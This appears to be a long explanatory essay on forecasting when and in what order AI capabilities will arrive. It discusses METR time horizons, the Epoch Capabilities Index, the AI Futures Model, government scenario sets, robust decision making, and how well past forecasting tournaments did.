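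METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The longest tasks they studied take people about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply, and the projection to a working month accounts for neither possibility.

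Changing the tasks makes old forecasts hard to judge. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra called that forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from the new tasks, so it can't be used to tell whether that forecast was too conservative. The earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 was also uncertain, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test it.

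### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons mostly cover software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects into one score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and was designed to compare AI systems that had never been tested on the same benchmark. A single benchmark can't distinguish between all systems, because GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on research-level mathematics, while the best recent systems would all score very highly on old tests of common sense.

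They assume that

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A system scores 50% on a benchmark when C equals D. A computer picks the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together, which in the original study meant 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, a chain of shared tests connects systems released years apart.

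GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best score rose by about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, and in September 2026 it reported a rise of about 14 points a year on that version. Two months later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

An index like this seems made for forecasting order. Each benchmark has a difficulty, so AI should reach 50% on the easier ones first. The slopes complicate this. Take benchmark A, with difficulty 3 and slope 1, and benchmark B, with difficulty 3.5 and slope 4:

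| | Capability needed for 50% | Capability needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.05 |

At 0.55 a year, AI passes 50% on A eleven months before B, but passes 90% on B about two years before A. The order in which AI reaches a milestone on two benchmarks can therefore depend on whether the milestone is worded as "usually succeeds" or "almost always succeeds". Slopes often differ in practice, and Epoch AI's fitted curves are steep for some benchmarks and shallow for others.

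The difficulty estimates are also least reliable for the benchmarks that matter most to a forecaster. When nearly every system scores close to zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve and give little indication of where it will rise. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### The AI Futures Model

A trend line contains no causes, so it can't allow for AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, turns inputs into milestones through a loop:

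1. People and AI tools write code and run experiments on the available chips, and so improve the algorithms.
2. Better algorithms and bigger training runs raise *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power a company would have needed, with older algorithms, to build an equally good system.
3. Effective compute determines how well AI codes and how good its research taste is.
4. Better AI then adds to the work in step 1.

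The loop passes through three main milestones. The Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so capable that the company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

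The modellers have to decide how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs, and their first method was to extrapolate time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how sensitive the forecast is to its inputs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon an Automated Coder needs at 80% success from three years of work to one. These changes, along with some new data, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

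The doubling time affects the forecast more than the threshold does. On a plain exponential trend, lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, so shortening each by six weeks brings the forecast forward by about 15 months.

Whether the trend is a plain exponential matters even more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes 3.6 months, then infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, and a system would pass any horizon, even a century of work, within that time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider disagreement about this a huge weakness of the method. They add that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They prefer to start from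 *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and extrapolate the growth of uplift minus one.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration and would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

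Lifland and colleagues responded by filtering the model, keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, and by setting simpler extrapolations beside it. These are their dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
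| Growth of uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of uplift as staff report it | Mid-2028 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but several of the methods draw on the same few facts about one company, some reported by its own staff, so they could all be wrong together. The filtered date also got later when the modellers required the histories to match a lower estimate for May as well.

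In all of these methods, the modellers assume an order instead of forecasting one. As in *AI 2027*, they define each milestone to include the one before it, so changing the parameters moves the dates and the gaps between them but can't change the order. The model also has no milestone for automating, say, half of all office work. Its results therefore couldn't show ordinary jobs being automated before research, as Erdil and Barnett forecast, even if that forecast is right.

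### Putting every task on one scale

Forecasters can use a trend to predict when AI will be able to do a task only if they know where the task falls on the trend's scale. To use the trend to predict which of two tasks AI will be able to do first, they need both tasks to be on the same scale.

The time a task takes humans is a poor universal measure of how hard it is for AI. A shop assistant folds a shirt in under a minute and the Putnam competition lasts six hours, so a ranking by human time would predict that AI can fold laundry long before it can do the Putnam, as AI researchers did in 2016. METR built its scale for software, where human time does predict difficulty well overall. Nguyen and Fithian point to two areas where it doesn't. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the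 same across a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs.

A general index avoids this problem by estimating difficulty from AI systems' own results. This works only if systems that do better on some benchmarks also tend to do better on others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks that test the same kind of skill and 0.68 between those that test different kinds. Ho and colleagues found that a system's index score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon (R² = 0.85). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single dimension accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 systems on five older benchmarks.

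The largest recent test, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used twelve benchmarks and the 96 system configurations that had scores on all of them. One common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Some of this could reflect time, since newer systems are better at everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out no fall at all. Zhu also predicted each of four benchmarks of professional work from the other eleven. A single average score explained 77% of the variation and a three-factor version explained 81%, so the extra factors added a little information.

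The correlation between test scores is good evidence that a company whose system leads on one test will do well on others, but much weaker evidence about which tasks AI will master first. Imagine three systems, released a year apart, that score 70%, 80% and 90% in mathematics and 1%, 2% and 3% at folding shirts. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated and a single factor explains them both, but the two skills are still many years apart. The order in which AI masters tasks depends on how difficult each one is, which the index can estimate only for tasks that AI has already begun to manage.

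### Jagged skills

Part of the unevenness between AI systems depends on which company built them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the second-largest pattern in its data, behind the dominant dimension, for Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw a similar split. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests geography from pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

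These differences are real but small next to the pace of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 on the mathematics part of the index and 164 on the software part. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, those six points equal about five months of progress. A gap this size could reverse the order of two milestones a few months apart, but not two a decade apart.

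The gap between AI systems and people looks larger outside the benchmarks. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, which a program can't easily score. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six systems real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

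Software tasks are less neatly ordered by difficulty than a single score suggests. When an AI system attempts the same METR task several times, it tends to succeed every time or fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of sets of attempts, compared with the roughly 60% expected from METR's curve. Whether a particular system can do a particular task therefore depends heavily on factors other than task length and general ability.

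Sudden jumps are a separate worry. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that smaller language models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones had. If skills arrive like that, a smooth average gives no warning. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Consider a sum with a ten-digit answer that counts as right only if every digit is right:

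| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole sum right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model's accuracy on individual digits in arithmetic can improve gradually while the share of sums it gets entirely right jumps. This helps forecasters who can measure per-digit accuracy, but most milestones people care about are like getting the whole sum right. A robot that gets 95% of the steps right when folding a shirt may still not end up with a folded shirt.

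Physical skills are the hardest case for a single scale. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found that the main dimension in a set of 12 benchmarks for physical AI had a rank correlation of 0.95 with general performance. But according to the paper, the suite was close to being a vision–language leaderboard. A good score for understanding pictures and video shows little about whether a machine can handle cloth. Nguyen and Fithian think a scale like METR's would be valuable for robotics but doubt that human time is the right yardstick.

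Finally, companies choose what to improve. Epoch AI found signs that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted. It found no clear acceleration on another coding test, where the system gets no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If a company moves its training effort from mathematics to spreadsheets, the relative difficulty of the two can change without any new discovery about either.

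### Skills in order of usefulness

A theory of how neural networks learn would be a better guide to the order in which capabilities arrive than past scores. The best-known attempt is *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and three colleagues at MIT. They proposed that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns them in order of how much each one reduces its errors. For example, a network would learn a skill that helps with one sentence in a hundred before one that helps with one in a million.

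The theory explains how jumps in single skills can add up to a smooth trend. If the k-th most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then a network that has learned the first n skills has a remaining avoidable error of roughly

error ∝ 1/n^α

This is a smooth power law, like the ones researchers observe as networks grow. Each skill arrives abruptly, but there are so many skills that the average changes smoothly.

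Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a set of small artificial puzzles that appeared at different frequencies in training. The network learned them one at a time, generally the most common first, while its average error fell smoothly. They then grouped the predictions of small language models into candidate skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the pattern the idea requires. In 2024 Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues built a simplified model that they could solve exactly. Its formulas for when each skill should appear matched the results from small networks trained on the same kind of puzzle. This is a fair test of the mechanism, but the researchers knew every skill and its frequency in advance, which nobody does for ordinary text.

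Recent progress also fits the theory badly unless one accounts for training after pretraining. Proofs of competition problems are rare in ordinary text, so a network that learned only by predicting text should learn to write them late. AI won at the Putnam early because companies added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which made a rare skill common in the training data. The theory can still hold within any one mix of training data, but the companies decide the mix and don't publish it.

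A cruder rule fits the evidence since 2024 better. Under this rule, AI masters skills sooner when a computer can check the result and the AI can practise many times quickly. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. Designing a good test of AI fails the first, because it takes an expert to judge whether the test is useful. Laundry fails the second because, although a camera can check a folded shirt, a robot can't fold a million shirts overnight. The rule gives the right order for these cases, but it's easy to write a rule that fits known cases, and this one could fail as soon as companies find a cheap way to train judgement.

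### Which pairs a trend can order

Extrapolation is most reliable for ordering tasks of the same kind that differ in length. AI should be able to complete a software project that takes a person a month before one that takes a working year, because both depend on the same trend. The gap between them is 3.6 doublings of the time horizon, or 13 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 25 months if it doubles every 7. An error in the doubling time would change the gap but not the order. The order would reverse only if the longer project were easier for AI than the shorter one, which is much more likely for individual projects than for large sets of them.

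To forecast which of two different kinds of work, such as programming and mathematics, AI will be able to do first, a forecaster needs a trend for each and a view of whether they speed up together. The result is a probability that one comes before the other, as in the earlier case of two medians with a correlation between them. The predicted order is of little use if the projected dates are only a few months apart.

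Other pairs lack a second trend to extrapolate. The French laundry robot's speed and the home robot Memo's autonomy are single results on different measures, so they don't form a trend. METR's task of designing new tests has a consistent measure, but the score in November 2026 is zero, which is compatible with a useful result in spring 2027 or in 2040.

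## Scenario planning

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty, such as when forecasters have only a single robot result and no trend to extend, or when experts' views of AI's path are too incompatible for them to agree on a probability. Planners describe several futures, check that each is internally consistent, and prepare for all of them without first deciding which is most likely.

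Pierre Wack made the classic argument for the method in *Scenarios* (1985), drawing on ten years of running a planning team at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right while the world stays much the same, so managers come to rely on them. Forecasts then fail at turning points, when a company most needs a warning. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economists was that American output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

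### Building a set of scenarios

The steps below broadly follow the order in the Asian Productivity Organization's 2021 training manual, *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning*. Suppose a labour ministry wants to prepare for AI that can do office work.

1. Choose the question and the period, say office jobs up to 2032.
2. List the driving forces, such as the supply of chips, training methods, employment law and public opinion.
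3. Separate what is already settled from what is uncertain.
4. Pick the two or three uncertainties that matter most and combine their extremes. If the ministry picks pace (fast or slow) and order (AI research or office work automated first), it has four combinations.
5. Drop any combination that contradicts itself, and write the others as short stories that explain what causes what.
6. Work out what each story would mean for the ministry's plans.
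7. Choose signposts, the events that would show which story is coming true.

The third step matters most for forecasting order. Wack calls something *predetermined* if it has already happened, or almost certainly will, but its consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. The order is very safe to forecast because the water has to pass each city before it can reach the next. Some AI milestones have an order like this, as when one includes another by definition, but most of the orders that forecasters argue about are of a different kind.

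### What happened at Shell

Shell's first attempts at scenario planning failed. In France, Wack's team combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would loosen its control of the oil market. Each of the four resulting scenarios suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted. In 1971 Shell's planners gave top managers four more scenarios, including one with no surprises and one in which oil-producing governments tripled their tax income per barrel. The managers could not use these to make decisions either, although they routinely risked millions of dollars on wells that might be dry. Wack argued that the difference was that geologists gave them theories and comparisons for judging a well, while the scenarios gave them only raw uncertainty.

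The planners then studied the people making the decisions. They calculated that Iran's oil reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, and that the number of years of oil left would fall quickly in every scenario. They concluded that Iran would stop trying to sell more oil and instead try to raise the price. The planners had asked what stayed the same across their scenarios and why, and so found that an outcome that had looked uncertain was nearly settled.

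Accounts differ on how much scenario planning helped Shell. The introduction to Wack's article credits the method with preparing managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) write that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group in London had written them without involving enough senior managers. Both accounts could be true of different rounds of scenarios. The 1971 scenario put the tripling of oil prices in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate, about two years later than it happened.

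Most evidence for the method consists of stories like this, often told by people who advise companies on using it. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe one case that includes a follow-up. A chemical company they call Alchemy wrote four scenarios around 2011 and tested its Asian supply chain against them. By mid-2014 the projects that suited most of the scenarios had gone smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how Alchemy would have done without the exercise.

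### Three things people call a scenario

Shell's planners produced a set of contrasting futures and did not have to say which was most likely. The set would succeed if it included something close to the real future and helped managers plan better.

*AI 2027* presents one detailed story as a best guess, with two alternative endings. Readers can fairly judge a story like this by comparing it with what happens.

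In a *stress test*, planners take an existing plan and look for a future that would break it. The future only has to be possible. A bank may test itself against a crash that it thinks has a 2% chance, and the test isn't flawed if the crash never comes.

Planners can confuse using scenarios as a stress test with using them to cover the range of possible futures. Britain's health department took three of the government's five AI scenarios and treated high capability as a given in all three. This is sensible for testing how hospitals would cope with advanced AI, but it leaves out the possibility that the department buys systems that never become reliable enough.

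### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the British government's shared set of AI scenarios. It covers six uncertainties: capability, who controls and can use the best models, security, adoption, job losses, and cooperation between countries.

The method dates from an earlier set, made in 2023 with five uncertainties. Two extremes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked each extreme against every other and removed combinations that made no sense. Ruling out a single pair removes eight of the 32, since the other three uncertainties can still take either value. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 team rewrote the stories and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. These are approximate scores for three of the six:

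| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Loss of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The five scenarios have only three levels of capability, and the order barely changes between them. At every level, AI does best at software and cybersecurity, and robots lag behind. In the slowest scenarios, robots repeat precise tasks in factories, and in the fastest they handle complex work in many industries. Even after Take-Off, the team expects large-scale automation of physical labour to lag behind that of cognitive work into the 2030s.

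The scenarios do seem to differ on whether AI automates research or ordinary jobs first. In the two middle futures, AI can do most remote work, while automated AI research runs into shortages of chips and data. In Take-Off, automated research sets off the rapid improvement. Research comes first only when progress is fast, so the set has no scenario for planners who expect AI to automate research first, but slowly.

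The set also has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, and that this assumption could be wrong.

### The OECD's scenarios

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) covers only capability, but in more detail. It scores nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, in four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In all four, the two physical abilities score lowest or joint lowest.

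They assume that each ability keeps roughly its present rate of progress relative to the others, so the main scenarios are supposed to differ in speed alone. But their projections of task length, at 50% success in mid-2030, put some tasks in a different order:

| Task | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over 1 month |
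| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |

Software stays well ahead of general computer use if progress slows, but computer use overtakes it if progress continues, because its horizon starts lower but doubles faster. The robot arm overtakes driving in the same way. Changing the assumed speed of progress can therefore change the order whenever two trends rise at different rates, even if assumptions about which ability is harder stay the same. The computer-use figure requires at least twelve doublings in under five years, so it is a shaky basis for a forecast.

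Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants, most of which deliberately change the order in which capabilities arrive. In "Digital-Only AI", problem solving improves by two levels while robots make no progress. In "Simple Robots", robotics has a breakthrough while other progress is slow, but physical skills only catch up with most of the others. No variant puts physical skills ahead of the rest. That omission is reasonable given robots' record, but researchers in 2016 would probably also have left out a scenario in which AI mastered the Putnam mathematics competition before it could do laundry.

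Neither exercise assigns probabilities. The experts the OECD consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", but thought a much wider range plausible.

Both sets of scenarios are going out of date quickly. The OECD's evidence stops in October 2025. By the month its paper appeared, the British team's figure for the longest time horizon on software tasks was already 12 hours, three times what "progress stalls" allows for 2030. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on newer tasks, is more than half of the two days that "progress slows" projects for 2030, if a day means 24 hours. Planners who use the slow scenarios should now treat them as futures in which AI stops improving almost at once. Bengio and colleagues also drew on the OECD's scenarios, so any gap in those scenarios can spread to other governments' plans.

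### Why a detailed story feels likely

Suppose a story has five steps in order, and each is 80% likely if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The story is twice as likely to be wrong as right, even though each step seems plausible on its own. Each step would have to be about 87% likely for the whole story to have an even chance of being right.

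People tend to think that adding detail makes a story likelier. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of this on 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations that year. The first group's geometric mean estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. The second event can't be likelier than the first, because it includes the first. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving people a reason for it.

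People are less likely to judge two events together more probable than one of them alone when they are asked to count cases. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 65% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. Someone reading *AI 2027* could imagine 100 futures and count how many still match the scenario after each step.

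Writing scenarios can also backfire by narrowing the range of outcomes people forecast. In a note to his 1995 MIT Sloan Management Review article *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker reports that this sometimes happened when people had to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they found their own reasons hard to believe.

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps lowers its overall probability less when some steps follow by definition, as some do in *AI 2027*. If two of the five steps were certain for this reason and the other three each had an 80% chance, the whole story would have a 51% chance. Dates, company decisions and political reactions lower the probability much more.

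Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario can be useful if its probability is 33%, or even 3%. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, not to build plans around a single date. They want governments to plan for AI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without having to agree on its probability. They would choose scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and are hard to handle, especially those nobody has prepared for. They add that plans made for hard cases often work in easier ones.

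A written scenario also makes its assumptions visible. *AI 2027* described the step from AI coder to AI researcher and estimated its length in years, so critics could dispute details that a median date alone would not have shown.

This seems a good defence of writing stories down, but it doesn't help a planner divide a limited budget among them. Money spent on one future isn't available for another, so any division involves some judgement about likelihood, even if only that a future is worth 5% of the money. It would help to know how rough that judgement can be.

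### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed *robust decision making*, in which analysts look for a plan that does tolerably well under many models, even if it is not the best plan under any of them.

1. They list the possible plans, the things they are unsure of, and how they will measure success.
2. They run every plan on a computer through thousands of combinations of assumptions, including models that contradict one another.
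3. They look for what the failures of each plan have in common.
4. They change the plan to fix those failures and run it again.

Shell's planners wrote scenarios first and then tested plans against them. The method used by Lempert and colleagues starts with a plan and ends with scenarios that describe the conditions under which it fails. When they applied it to growth and pollution over the coming century, fixed policies did badly in many futures. A more robust policy set near-term targets that later governments could relax if the costs proved too high.

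In an example small enough to work by hand, a government has one budget and considers three orders in which AI might automate work: AI research first, office work first, or manual work first. It could spend all the money on securing and inspecting AI laboratories, spend all of it on helping office workers who lose their jobs, or spend half now, divided between the two, and hold back the rest until it can see which order is coming. The numbers are invented units of harm, so lower is better. The *regret*, in brackets, is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for that order.

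| Policy | Research first | Office work first | Manual work first | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure laboratories | 10 (0) | 50 (40) | 60 (30) | 40 |
| Help office workers | 90 (80) | 10 (0) | 40 (10) | 80 |
| Spend half, then decide | 35 (25) | 25 (15) | 30 (0) | 25 |

Holding money back is the best policy only if manual work comes first, a scenario that neither official set includes. But its worst-case regret is the smallest of any policy considered. It also has the lowest average harm whenever the chance of "research first" is between about 21% and 50%, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two scenarios. Forecasters who put that chance at 25% and 45% disagree a good deal about AI, but they should choose the same policy.

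Schoemaker and Phadnis describe the same idea in business terms. Companies should commit fully to "no regret" moves, which make sense in every scenario, and buy options on the rest, for example by building a factory in stages. After freight network planners worked through four long-range scenarios, they no longer preferred to start large projects at once and favoured flexible ones instead.

The next step is to look for conditions under which the winning policy, "spend half, then decide," fails. It works only if the government can tell which order is coming. Suppose AI automates research inside a company and nobody outside notices for a year. The policy's harm under "research first" might then rise from 35 to 75. Its regret would be 65, and securing the laboratories now would have the smallest worst regret. The two policies tie when the harm is 50. The government's choice therefore depends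 less on the probability of each order than on how soon it would notice that AI had automated research.

### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is an event that planners choose in advance as a reason to revise a plan. A trigger also ties the event to a particular action, so that planners don't have to debate the action again when the event happens. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider any plan based on long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

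If METR's trend holds, the best public models will, around May 2027, be able to complete tasks that take human experts two working weeks, or about 80 hours, though with only a 50% success rate.

AI completing long software projects is a good signpost for the pace of progress but a poor one for its order, because nearly every account of AI's path has this happening early. Suppose a planner thinks AI is equally likely to automate research first or other jobs first. If the software milestone is 90% likely on one path and 80% likely on the other, seeing it raises the probability of the first path only from 50% to 53%. An event that is 60% likely on one path and 10% likely on the other would raise it to 86%. One such event would be an AI company no longer needing human researchers while most offices still need their staff.

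Such events are hard to observe from outside because they happen inside companies. Sarma and colleagues want the leading laboratories to measure how much of their research AI does, in a standard form that they could share if necessary. They expect individual companies to be reluctant, since the figures could help competitors or attract regulators, so they suggest an agreement arranged by the industry or by government.

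Even public signposts need someone to watch them. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American military, had 15 experts rate about 100 signals in five categories every quarter and debate the 20 to 30 most relevant. Its planners spotted a slowdown in companies' use of radio tags for tracking goods and adjusted their own plans earlier as a result.

People can also see a signal and misread it. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a submarine captain who heard explosions on shore on December 7, 1941, and assumed a crew was blasting a new road from Pearl Harbor to Honolulu. They think the most valuable signals are sometimes those that fit none of the scenarios, since these suggest that the set itself is wrong. Robots that could wire an unfamiliar house while AI still couldn't run a small office would fit none of the British or OECD scenarios.

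## How past forecasts did on speed

Several groups have now graded AI forecasts that have come due. Most of these forecasts underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities and revenue would grow. The ones that were too fast were mostly about public worry over AI or came from prominent people in the industry.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages of discussion and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

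By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
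| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% amounts to odds of about 42 to 1 against, and the experts' 8.6% to about 11 to 1.

Events given a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so one low forecast is little evidence of poor forecasting. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same improvement in language models drove all of them. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four by the superforecasters' figures would be 2.3%, which is still low but much weaker evidence against their forecasts.

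The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their mistake about AI did not come from general caution about technology.

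Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

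The institute explains that a rule of no change had a good average over the 38 questions because many of them were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. AI benchmark scores move quickly, and the rule would have been badly wrong about every row of the table, so its average is no reason to use it for AI.

An earlier experiment gave a similar result. From 2021 to 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks, including MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters again underestimated progress.

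### A survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over 2025, and 421 replied, mostly readers of its newsletter or followers on X. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

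These are their median forecasts for five benchmarks. The last column is the actual gain divided by the forecast gain, so 1 means the forecast was right and a higher number means AI improved faster than forecast. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised a score soon after the survey opened, the table measures gains from the higher score.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
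|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

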